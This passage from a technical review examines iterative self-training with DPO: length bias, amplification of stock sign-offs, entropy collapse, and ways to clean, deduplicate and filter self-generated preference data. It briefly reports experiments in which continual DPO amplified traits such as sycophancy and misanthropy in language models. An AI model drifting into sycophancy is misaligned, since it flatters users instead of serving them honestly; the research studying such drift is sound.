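The evidence that the gate improves the answers themselves is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 chose the gated models' answers in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but each test used only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi did not use human raters or standard benchmarks, and they list the balance between safety and helpfulness as future work.

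Ren and Sutherland proposed supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO, without changing the DPO loss function. They wanted to make the rejected answer likely enough that lowering its probability causes less squeezing. They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B, using ChatGPT and Claude 3 to compare the resulting model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned only on the chosen answers.

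| DPO epochs | Win rate, ChatGPT | Win rate, Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse at first, but it won after DPO. Mouiche and Bahi's results for Pythia-410M are less encouraging. The chosen answers fell by 12.20, compared with 11.90 under ordinary DPO, although unrelated answers fell less. The reported margin of 8.86 is also uncertain, because another table in their paper gives a fall of 23.26 for the rejected answers, which would imply a margin of 11.06. The two studies used different models and measured different outcomes, so they don't directly contradict each other.

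The method suits some self-critique pipelines better than others. The extra training pass makes little difference when both answers are fresh samples from the fine-tuned model, because the rejected answer is already fairly likely. If the rejected answers are harmful drafts, the pass trains the model to comply with dangerous requests and relies on DPO to reverse this.

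## What repeated rounds of self-training do

Mouiche and Bahi tested their remedies on fixed sets of pairs. In a self-training loop, each trained model writes the answers for the next round, so any habit that one round strengthens is more common in the next round's data.

### Answers that grow longer each round

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B in a loop where it judged its own answers, and later projects usually start from this loop. The first of their three "iterations" was fine-tuning on outside data, and the other two were rounds of DPO on pairs the model generated itself.

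| | Before DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The model became a slightly better judge, although no round gave it new examples of judging. But its answers also grew longer, by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second, presumably measured in characters. The win rates were based on GPT-4's judgements, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length may explain part of the gain. They also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and ranked the models in the same order as GPT-4. This is evidence that the answers improved,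 but people tend to choose longer answers too. The small losses on maths and science questions suggest that the model was not gaining knowledge. The researchers did not measure how varied its answers were.

Even a single round of DPO can make answers much longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths they had trained on. A smaller β made the answers even longer.

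A small bias can have a large effect because DPO's ideal solution depends on the exponential of the reward difference divided by β. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. The ideal solution then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5 when β = 0.5, by 7.4 when β = 0.1, and by 55 when β = 0.05. Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, but the predicted shift is in the same direction as the one Park and colleagues observed.

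Their remedy adds the difference in length to the margin inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\ln\sigma\bigl(m+c\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and c sets the strength of the correction. With c = 0.01 and a margin of zero, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.27 in the gradient instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. Pairs in which length could explain the preference therefore have less effect on training.

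The corrected models' answers stayed much closer in length to those of the model before DPO. At the same β, the correction did not significantly change how often GPT-4 preferred their answers. It was more useful with a small β, where the corrected models' answers were about as long as those from ordinary DPO with β = 0.5, but GPT-4 preferred them clearly more often. The correction seems to let a model move further from the reference without making its answers longer.

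In a loop, the longer answers also become the next round's training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the length bias at this point in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their method, DICE, starts with a model that has already had one round of DPO on outside preferences. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers compute each answer's implicit reward and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest for the next round. The model never writes a critique or a verdict, so the choice of answers depends only on how the previous round of training changed the model.

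In the first set of pairs, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers subtracted a fixed penalty per character from each answer's reward and searched for the penalty that brought the average gap closest to zero. With a penalty of 0.023 per character, the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones.

The penalty was tested on Zephyr 7B, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, with only self-generated pairs. The length-controlled win rate in the table adjusts for the judge's bias towards long answers.

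| Penalty per character | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| 0.046 | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Doubling the penalty made the answers much shorter and lowered their quality overall. The penalty therefore has to be tuned for each dataset, which the search does without training a model for every candidate value.

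Qian's attempt to balance average lengths failed, but DICE's worked fairly well. One possible reason is that DICE applies its length penalty to every candidate's score before forming pairs, so a longer answer can win only if its reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty for its extra characters. The two projects also used different models, languages and judges, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of balancing works.

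### Gains that shrink after the first round

Yuan and colleagues expected their gains to level off in realistic settings, but stopped before observing this. Chen, Liu and colleagues ran two rounds in their main experiments and compared DICE with simpler loops. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama-3-8B, round 1 | Llama-3-8B, round 2 |
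|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Model scores its own answers | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

Before these rounds, Zephyr's win rate was 12.7% and Llama's was 18.2%. DICE raised each model's win rate by more than six percentage points in the first round, but in the second by only 1.7 points for Zephyr and 2.5 for Llama. The researchers saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

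The method in the self-scoring row resembles Yuan and colleagues' but leaves out their special training for the judge. Its results slipped in the second round on Zephyr but kept improving on Llama. The researchers suspect that whole-number scores from 0 to 5 are too coarse to distinguish between answers that are all fairly good. This problem should get worse over repeated rounds, as the answers improve and become more alike.

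Repeating DPO on the original pairs made Zephyr much worse. The researchers suggest that overfitting and stale data caused this, since the answers in those pairs came from other models and resembled Zephyr's own writing less with each round. Using new answers from Zephyr avoids the stale data, but an imperfect judge then has to label them. DICE gave its best results on Zephyr when half of the training pairs were new and half came from UltraFeedback, the original preference data.

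Llama-3-8B is also the base of Zhang's model, so these results are closer to the central case than those from Yuan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model. However, neither project used critiques or revisions, or reported loop rates or the variety of answers. Answers could become less varied even while the win rate rises.

### A formula for the whole loop

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse many rounds of training mathematically. They consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers and assume that every round reaches the exact optimum of its loss. Their main analysis uses IPO, the variant of DPO with a finite target for the margin, because its optimum has a simple formula.

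Let P_ij be the probability that the judge prefers answer i to answer j. The model after round t is π_t, and it gives the next model these probabilities:

$$\ln\pi_{t+1}(i)=\alpha\ln\pi_t(i)+(1-\alpha)\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)+\beta\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)+\text{const}$$

The sum is answer i's average win rate against answers drawn from the training data, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The data in each round are a mixture:

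$$\mu_t=\lambda\,\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_0$$

A share λ of the data comes from the current model, and the rest comes from a fixed source, π_0, such as an older checkpoint. With λ = 1, all the data are on-policy. The refresh parameter α controls the reference model. Every round uses the same base reference, π_ref, at α = 0 and the latest model at α = 1, where nothing pulls the model back to where it began. Values in between blend the two references. DICE uses the latest model as both the reference and the starting point of each round, which corresponds to α = 1.

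Their β is the reciprocal of DPO's, so a larger value moves the model further from the reference. A value of 2 here corresponds to 0.5 in DPO's notation, and the common DPO setting of 0.1 corresponds to 10 in theirs. Following their advice to reduce β will therefore make the updates more aggressive in an ordinary DPO script.

### How fast one sign-off can spread

Suppose the model can give only two types of reply, one with a stock sign-off and one without. The judge prefers the reply with the sign-off 70% of the time, β is 2, and the base reference gives each type a 50% probability.

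Against an opponent with a sign-off, a reply with one wins 50% of the time and a plain reply wins 30%. Against a plain opponent, the figures are 70% and 50%. The sign-off is worth 0.2 in win rate either way. Multiplied by β, this adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a sign-off, the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a plain reply. If s_t is the log-odds after round t, the update becomes

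$$s_{t+1}=\alpha\,s_t+0.4$$

The base reference adds nothing here because the logarithm of even odds is zero. For α below 1, the log-odds settle at 0.4/(1 − α). The table shows the share of replies with a sign-off, starting from 50%.

| Refresh α | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 68% | 69% | 69% |
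| 0.9 | 60% | 75% | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% | 88% | 98% | tends to 100% |

The judge's preference is the same in every row and does not grow stronger between rounds. With a fixed reference, that preference counts once, however many rounds the project runs. With a refreshed reference, part of each earlier gain carries over, and the next round adds to it. The four settings are identical after one round, and the last two settings differ by two percentage points after three. A short experiment like Yuan and colleagues' could not show where such a loop would end.

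The on-policy share λ drops out of the calculation because the sign-off has the same advantage against both types of opponent. Adding old answers to the comparisons would therefore not slow the sign-off's spread if the same judge labels them.

The mix of sampled answers can matter when there are more than two types of answer. Suppose the judge prefers a good answer A to a good answer B 70% of the time, and a poor answer C loses to A in 95% of comparisons and to B in 89%. Comparisons with C barely separate A from B, because both nearly always win. If 80% of the sampled answers are of type C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, A's average win rate is about 0.09 higher than B's. Once C has disappeared, the difference is 0.2. Chen, He and colleagues prove a general version of this for IPO, in which sampling more from the top of the ranking widens the gaps between the leading answers.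 The loop may therefore narrow the range of good answers faster as the model stops writing bad ones.

DPO behaves differently in this example. If the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as these nearly do, the ideal DPO solution doesn't depend on which answers the data contain. Otherwise, the sampling affects the result even with unlimited data. The researchers show that small shifts towards more even sampling, or towards the lowest-ranked answer, reduce an average of the gaps between answers. This is weaker than the IPO result, which applies to every pair.

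DPO also takes larger steps. In the sign-off example, the reward difference that fits a 70% preference is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With the same β of 2, the first round would raise the share of sign-offs to 84% instead of 60%. At the usual DPO setting of 0.1, the ideal solution would put it above 99.9% after one round. Actual runs make a limited number of small updates and stop far short of this, so the table is a better guide to how gains accumulate than to how many rounds a project can safely run.

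### When the loop settles, narrows or circles

Chen, He and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a single set of probabilities, whatever model it starts from, if

$$\alpha+\frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\lVert A\rVert<1$$

The matrix A contains the judge's preferences with 0.5 subtracted from each, so it is zero for a judge that is always undecided. Its norm, the double-barred term, measures how far the preferences are from 0.5. In the sign-off example the norm is 0.2, so with β = 2 and fully on-policy data, the condition becomes α + 0.2 < 1. This guarantees convergence for any refresh α below 0.8.

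The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. At a refresh of 0.9 the condition does not hold, yet the share of sign-offs still settles at 98%. This also shows that convergence does not guarantee a healthy range of answers, because the probabilities may stop changing with almost all of the probability on one reply.

With more types of answer, the guarantee requires a much lower β. With four types, a refresh of 0.5, fully on-policy data and no knowledge of the judge's preferences, β has to stay below about 0.67. DPO's β is the inverse of this one, so it would have to be above about 1.5, fifteen times the common setting of 0.1.

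The entropy-collapse theorem covers preferences with a clear ranking. Each answer must do at least as well as the next one down against every opponent, and strictly better against at least one. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the answers, and it is zero when one answer has all of it. If α = 1, the top answer's probability tends to 100% and the entropy to zero. If α is below 1, some variety always survives, but the top answer's probability eventually satisfies

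$$\pi_t(1)\ge 1-\frac{1}{\exp\!\left(\dfrac{\beta\lambda\delta}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)-1}$$

Here δ is the smallest gap between any answer and the next one down, measured against the fixed source and multiplied by that source's share of the data, 1 − λ. Stronger updates and more refresh both raise the guaranteed minimum towards 100%.

This bound is often too loose to be useful. In the sign-off example with a refresh of 0.9 and half the data on-policy, the bound is below zero, while the update rule gives 98%. The bound also doesn't establish the claim, implied by the researchers' practical advice, that more on-policy data always makes collapse worse. Because δ shrinks as λ grows, the bound is tightest when half the data are on-policy and gives no information when all of them are.

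The researchers also argue that a more diverse reference model can't fundamentally prevent the narrowing. That is true at full refresh, where the base reference soon stops mattering, but at lower refresh values their formula gives it a lasting influence. If the base reference in the example wrote sign-offs only 10% of the time, the share would settle at 14% instead of 60% for a refresh of 0, 20% instead of 69% for 0.5, and 86% instead of 98% for 0.9. A clean base reference is therefore worth having, as long as later rounds stay tied to it.

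A judge's preferences need not form a ranking at all. It might prefer a brief reply to a thorough one, a thorough reply to a friendly one, and a friendly reply to a brief one. Such cycles can arise when different annotators, or different criteria, decide different comparisons. If each preference in the cycle has a probability of 0.5 + a, the loop keeps oscillating around an even split when

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1$$

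When one type becomes common, the type that beats it spreads, and then the third type overtakes that one. With 70% preferences, a refresh of 0.5 and fully on-policy data, oscillation begins once β exceeds 7.5. For DPO the threshold is a quarter of that, about 1.9. This corresponds to 0.53 in DPO's own notation, where values below the threshold are unstable, so the common setting of 0.1 is well inside the unstable range. At full refresh, any amount of on-policy data prevents the loop from settling. Mixing in off-policy data does help in this case, because it keeps the opponents from changing with the model.

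The researchers tested the formula on preferences derived from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four answers to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of answers, they picked one of the five ratings at random and converted the difference in score into a probability, so that an answer rated one point higher had a 73% chance of being preferred. This gave 118 prompts with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with the clear ranking that their collapse results assume, apart from possible ties.

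They then applied the update rule 3,000 times per prompt, starting from equal probabilities. On the cyclic prompts, the oscillations grew on average with more refresh or a larger βλ, though the amount varied widely between prompts. On the ranked prompts, the same changes drove the entropy close to zero.

These simulations repeat a formula on lists of four answers, without a language model. They can't show how training on one prompt changes the replies to others, which is how a sign-off spreads to every refusal. The preferences are also partly artificial. Drawing a rating at random for each pair creates cycles that a single consistent judge might not have, though fewer than 2% of the prompts had them. When the rating drawn is verbosity, the wordier answer automatically wins. The results suggest that narrowing is a more common danger than oscillation, but the exact frequencies are weak evidence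 about a real judge.

### Most traits fade, except in continual DPO

Experiments on real language models in 2026 produced much less amplification than the formula might suggest. The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and an effusive, mystical tone they called bliss. They fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples with the trait, had it write new examples, and trained the next model on those. Every cycle started from the original model, so only the data carried over. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a 15-point increase as amplification if it lasted beyond the fourth cycle.

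In most runs the trait stayed level or faded. When the researchers trained base models on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. Supervised fine-tuning of chat models gave similar results, and small changes in the amount of data could turn growth into decay. One amplified model, seeded with superstitious optimism, eventually wrote only clover and sparkle emojis. This resembles the looping in Zhang's model, but it was rare and began with deliberately extreme examples.

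Only continual DPO reliably increased bliss, sycophancy, superstitious optimism and misanthropy, and it did so under a wide range of settings. Each cycle started from the latest checkpoint, with its recent answers as the chosen ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. The growth almost vanished when every cycle started from the original model instead. Supervised fine-tuning from the latest checkpoint did not reproduce it, so the growth needed both the preference loss and the accumulated training.

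This pattern fits the sign-off example. Plain imitation has no judge, which is equivalent to setting the gain of 0.4 to zero, so nothing pushes the share in a particular direction. DPO does push it, and these pushes can add up when each round continues from the latest model. In a related result, Yuan and colleagues found that training on preference pairs improved their model, but adding only high-scoring answers as fine-tuning examples did not.

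The continual DPO runs only partly match a model training on its own critiques. Their labels always favoured the newest model, so every pair rewarded whatever distinguished that model from the original. A judge that picks between two samples from the same model rewards a trait only if it prefers that trait and the samples differ in it. The measurements are also noisy, with 12 test prompts per trait. The finding is reassuring about loops that only imitate, but it gives little reassurance about repeated rounds of DPO with a biased judge.

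Restarting from the original model each round discards the improvements that earlier rounds made to the model's weights, and only the training data can preserve them. This may be acceptable for a small self-critique project, since the original model is at hand and a second or third round needs little more computing time than the first.

### Keeping old data and choosing rare answers

Variety can also disappear without any judge. If a model gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 times on average, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. A new model trained only on that sample has no example to learn from, so the next sample is even less likely to contain one. Most work on recursive training data calls this process model collapse. The formula for repeated rounds leaves out this process because it assumes unlimited data in every round.

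Whether models collapse under repeated self-training depends on what happens to the old data. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan et al., 2024) compared replacing old data with accumulating it, using simple statistical models and fine-tuned language models. The models collapsed when each generation's output replaced all earlier data. Performance remained stable when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original real data, even though the real share kept shrinking. Performance declined slowly when each generation trained on only a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data.

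Those experiments used ordinary training on example texts, where an old example pulls the model back towards the original distribution, but an old answer in a preference pair may not. If the current judge prefers a new answer with the sign-off, the old answer becomes another rejected example and the pair adds to the drift. Old pairs are more useful if they keep labels from a different judge. DICE's replayed pairs did, because their labels came from UltraFeedback rather than the model's own implicit reward. A project that stores data between rounds should therefore keep the original labels as well as the texts.

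*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) changes which answers form a pair but keeps the DPO loss. The method samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores each answer for quality and for how unusual it is within the pool. It then chooses a rare answer from the high-quality ones and rejects a common answer from the low-quality ones. In tests on invented personal profiles and short stories, the trained models gave more varied answers at similar quality.

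This rule would weaken the constant advantage the judge gives the common reply in the sign-off example. As sign-offs spread, a good plain answer becomes unusual and is more likely to be chosen, while poor answers with the sign-off are more likely to be rejected. The pressure towards the sign-off would then depend on how common it already is, and could reverse before the sign-off becomes dominant. Nobody has reported testing this on self-critique data. The rule also needs a reliable quality threshold, because garbled answers are also rare and could otherwise be chosen, and a pool large enough to contain some answers without the sign-off.

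## Cleaning, filtering and deduplicating self-generated data

Faults that never enter the training data can't spread from one round to the next. Zhang traced the loops to emojis in the revisions, then suggested in 2025 that a stronger model should clean the revisions before training. Zhang tried this in the 2026 follow-up.

### What GPT-4o-mini removed

Zhang used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, for the cleaning. Zhang instructed it to cut repeated sentences and closing pleasantries to a single occurrence, remove runs of generic sign-offs, and strip emojis and stray non-English characters. It also deleted unfinished sentences where responses broke off, and repaired any spacing and punctuation that these edits had disturbed.

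The instructions also told GPT-4o-mini not to answer or continue the conversation, not to add facts or caveats, and to return clean responses unchanged. It had to preserve whether the response refused or complied, and how firmly. Without that rule, it could turn a half-hearted refusal into a firm one, and any gain in safety might then come from GPT-4o-mini's own judgment.

Zhang cleaned the revisions before supervised fine-tuning, then cleaned both answers in each preference pair before GPT-4o judged them. Zhang added the second pass because a small model trained on clean revisions may still repeat itself, and DPO would then train on the repetition. The two passes covered about 22,000 responses, and the final dataset had 9,844 training pairs and 985 test pairs.

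Cleaning before judging may also make the labels fairer. If GPT-4o favours emojis as GPT-4 Turbo does, removing them from both answers prevents that bias from affecting the verdict. Zhang used separate calls for cleaning and judging so that the editing could not influence the verdict, although a combined call would have cost about a third as much.

### Healthy training curves, but no test for loops

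During supervised fine-tuning, the loss fell from 2.06 to 1.73 without spikes. DPO was a single pass through the pairs with β = 0.1.

| DPO step | Reward, chosen | Reward, rejected | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.316 |
| 20 | 0.272 | 0.091 | 0.180 | 0.625 |
| 30 | 0.423 | 0.118 | 0.306 | 0.658 |
| 39 | 0.469 | 0.093 | 0.377 | 0.676 |

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. The starting accuracy of 0.316 is probably an artefact. Before the first update, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair is a tie, and common DPO code counts ties as errors. Zhang interprets the rise from 0.316 as evidence that the model started below chance and learned the preference, but a rise from about 0.5 to 0.68 is a fairer description. These figures appear to come from the training pairs, and Zhang reports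 no accuracy for the 985 test pairs.

The model's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next token, fell from 1.199 to 1.136. Zhang takes this mild decline as evidence against collapse, because a model stuck on a few tokens would have an entropy close to zero. But DPO generates no text during training, so the logged entropy must come from the model's predictions on the cleaned answers. It doesn't measure what the model does after it writes its first sign-off.

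Zhang also notes that the curves match "the healthy portion" of those from the 2025 run. That run produced the model that looped, so curves like these can't rule out loops.

The project includes programs to measure repetition, helpfulness and attack success, but Zhang reports no results from them. The project also has no control run on uncleaned data. Zhang planned to compare four versions (no filter, a rule-based filter, cleaning by a language model, and a hybrid) but ran only the one with cleaning by a language model. The 2025 run can't serve as the control because it used about half as many preference pairs. We also don't know how many responses GPT-4o-mini changed, or how often it followed the rule about refusals.

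This student project shows that the pipeline trains stably on cleaned data, but not whether the cleaning prevented loops. Zhang expects some repetition to remain. The datasets and both models are public, so anyone with a suitable processor could measure how often the finished model loops. Testing the effect of the cleaning would also require training a model on the uncleaned data.

### How Meta cleaned the data for Llama 3

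Meta found similar faults on a much larger scale in Llama 3's fine-tuning data, most of which came from models. In early rounds, the researchers noticed too many emojis and exclamation marks, so they wrote rules to remove or edit the affected examples. They also identified overused apologetic phrases such as "I'm sorry" and balanced the share of examples that contained them. An assistant sometimes has to apologise, so deleting every apology would have created a new fault.

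For preference training, human annotators graded on a four-level scale how much better the chosen answer was. Meta kept pairs in the top two levels and discarded those in which the chosen answer was slightly or marginally better. Zhang's pipeline had no such grades, so it gave narrow and decisive wins equal weight.

Meta also removed examples that were close in meaning, even if their wording differed. This is semantic deduplication, and it works as follows:

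1. A language model called RoBERTa represents each complete dialogue as a list of numbers, and the researchers group dialogues with similar lists into clusters.
2. Within each cluster, they sort the dialogues by quality score multiplied by difficulty score.
3. They go down the sorted list and compare each dialogue with those already seen in the cluster, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.
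4. They keep the dialogue only if its highest similarity stays below a threshold.

Suppose a cluster holds three dialogues with combined scores of 9, 6 and 4, and the similarity threshold is 0.9. The procedure keeps the first. If the second has a similarity of 0.95 to the first, the procedure removes it. If the third has a similarity of 0.6 to both, the procedure keeps it, despite its having the lowest score. Sorting by score ensures that the procedure keeps the best version of each conversation.

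Meta's account is a useful record of what an experienced team thought necessary, but it doesn't measure how much the emoji rules or the deduplication contributed. The data also came from several models over six rounds and had human preference labels, so the setting is quite different from self-critique.

### Repetition within an answer, across answers and across prompts

Text can repeat itself in three places, and a filter for one can miss the others entirely.

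Repetition within a response includes rows of emojis and looping sentences. A program can find it by checking one text at a time, and most of GPT-4o-mini's edits dealt with it. Repetition across responses means answers to different questions share wording, such as a closing line. Repetition across prompts means the same or nearly the same question appears several times.

The shared closing line is the hardest of these to catch. The five invented revisions below all end with "Please let me know if you have any further questions. Have a great day!"

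| Subject of the prompt | Revision before the ending |
|---|---|
| Bank robbers | Armed robbery endangers staff and customers, and most robbers are caught. |
| A neighbour's wifi | Using someone's network without permission invades their privacy and may be illegal. |
| Shoplifting | Stores lose money to theft, and a conviction can follow you for years. |
| A forged prescription | Forging a prescription is a crime, and a doctor can suggest safer options. |
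| Revenge on a colleague | It may help to speak to your manager or to someone you trust. |

No two of the five texts are identical, so exact deduplication keeps them all. Near-duplicate filters often use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. The ten pairs score between 0.52 and 0.63, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 also keeps all five, although the ending makes up about half of each text. Real revisions have longer bodies, which would lower the scores further. Semantic deduplication would probably do no better, because the revisions are about different subjects.

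Counting how often each sentence occurs exposes the problem. The five revisions contain 15 sentences, but only seven different ones. Five of these occur once, and the two closing sentences occur five times each. A project could run the same count over 10,000 revisions in seconds and read the most frequent sentences. In Zhang's looping output, "questions" sometimes became "inquiries", which would split the count, so it helps to count five-word sequences too, such as "If you have any further", which is the same in both versions.

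Once a common ending has been identified by counting, deleting that sentence keeps far more data than deleting whole examples. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 revisions share a sign-off and the project wants it in at most 5% of them. Cutting the sentence from 7,500 revisions meets that limit and keeps all 10,000. Dropping whole revisions would leave only 2,105, of which 105 have the sign-off. The 5% limit is a choice, much like Meta's balancing of apologies.

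GPT-4o-mini could not do this balancing in Zhang's pipeline because it processed one response at a time. Its instructions also allowed one closing pleasantry to remain in each response. If every revision kept one, the cleaned data would have no repetition within a response, but every response would still end the same way. Zhang doesn't report how many cleaned revisions end alike.

Prompts need checking as well as responses. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), Ant Group's Ling Team reports that the synthetic fine-tuning data for its large models, especially the code, contained many similar response patterns. The team converted prompts and responses into lists of numbers and removed examples with high cosine similarity. Removing the most similar 10% to 20% did not harm the models' core abilities, though the team does not claim that it improved them.

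The team tried to enlarge its DPO dataset by sampling new responses to existing prompts at different temperatures, which control how random the output is. Performance was slightly worse than with the original dataset. The report gives no figures for this experiment, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a project with spare computing time should collect more prompts before sampling more pairs from the ones it has.

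### Choosing pairs by quality and by gap

A preference pair can be mislabelled even when the text of both answers is clean. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) audited popular preference datasets and found that in 20% to 30% of pairs, the rejected answer scored at least as high as the chosen one. The scores come from a reward model with its own biases, so some of these pairs may be labelled correctly.

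One filter compares the chosen answer with what the model can already write. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) first trains a reward model on the preference data. At the start of each pass through the data, the current model writes a new answer to every prompt. If the reward model scores the new answer above the chosen one, the filter permanently removes the pair, so it becomes stricter as the model improves.

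The experiment used Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's dialogue data. The fine-tuned model generated three quarters of the responses and the rest were original, so the setting is fairly close to self-training, though without critiques. GPT-4o compared responses from the model before and after DPO.

| Data | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, filtered DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | 89.1% | 94.4% |

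For a self-critique project, this filter would remove revisions that are worse than what the model now generates. However, it needs a reward model, which small projects choose DPO to avoid. A reward model that scores answers higher for containing emojis would also keep the pairs with emojis in the chosen answer. Morimura and colleagues tested only small models and did not filter on the rejected answer.

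Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, instead use the rejected answer to judge the prompt. They reason that unclear prompts produce poor, widely varying answers. They sampled 64 answers per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, paired the best with the worst, and kept a prompt only if the rejected answer was good enough and long enough and the gap between the two rewards was small. Compared with DPO on unfiltered prompts, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, by 9.4 points to 57.8%.

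This gain may not carry over to safety training. Yu and colleagues found that the filter removed unsafe prompts as well as noisy and ambiguous ones. Red-teaming prompts are unsafe by design, so the same thresholds could delete the data that harmlessness training depends on. The length rule would also penalise prompts whose rejected answer is a short refusal.

Other recent filters use signals that take less compute. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) drops malformed answers, pairs with equal scores and pairs whose answers differ in length by more than 100 words. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which trains models that process images as well as text, started with 5,733 self-generated pairs. It removed any pair in which either answer had too high a perplexity under the reference model. It then kept the pairs in the central 95%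 by log-probability margin, which is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's.

The perplexity rule misses loops. A repeated sentence becomes easier to predict with every copy, so a loop lowers an answer's average perplexity and passes a filter that has only an upper limit. Catching loops would also require a lower limit or a direct count of repeated phrases.

Researchers disagree about the best size for the gap. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, point out that some studies favour easy pairs with large gaps and others favour hard pairs with small ones. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports better results from selecting pairs by the gap in DPO's own implicit reward than from selecting them by margin. According to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language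 Model Alignment* (2025), most filters treat quality as a property of the data alone and overlook the model and training settings. If that is right, a threshold that works in one project may need adjusting for another.

For pairs of similar refusals, Razin and colleagues' experiment is more relevant than any of these, because it measured refusals after training. They filtered pairs by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were, which a reward gap may not reflect. Two refusals can differ clearly in reward and still be similar enough to cause displacement.

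### How weak answers can still improve a model

Filters that keep only pairs with excellent chosen answers may be stricter than DPO requires. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than its own. They removed from a public preference dataset every answer written by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen answers lowered this to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

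The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote all the chosen answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote all the rejected answers, so no judge was needed to label them. DPO on these pairs raised the model's average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the model's original preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o's judgments, gave 63.0.

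In another test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas fine-tuning on its own answers alone lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but here the chosen answers were self-generated, as they are in self-critique.

This seems to contradict *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. That study sorted answers to the same prompts into five levels of quality. When the rejected answers were the worst ones, improving the chosen answers from low to best quality raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answers were the best ones, changing the rejected answers from high to worst quality raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

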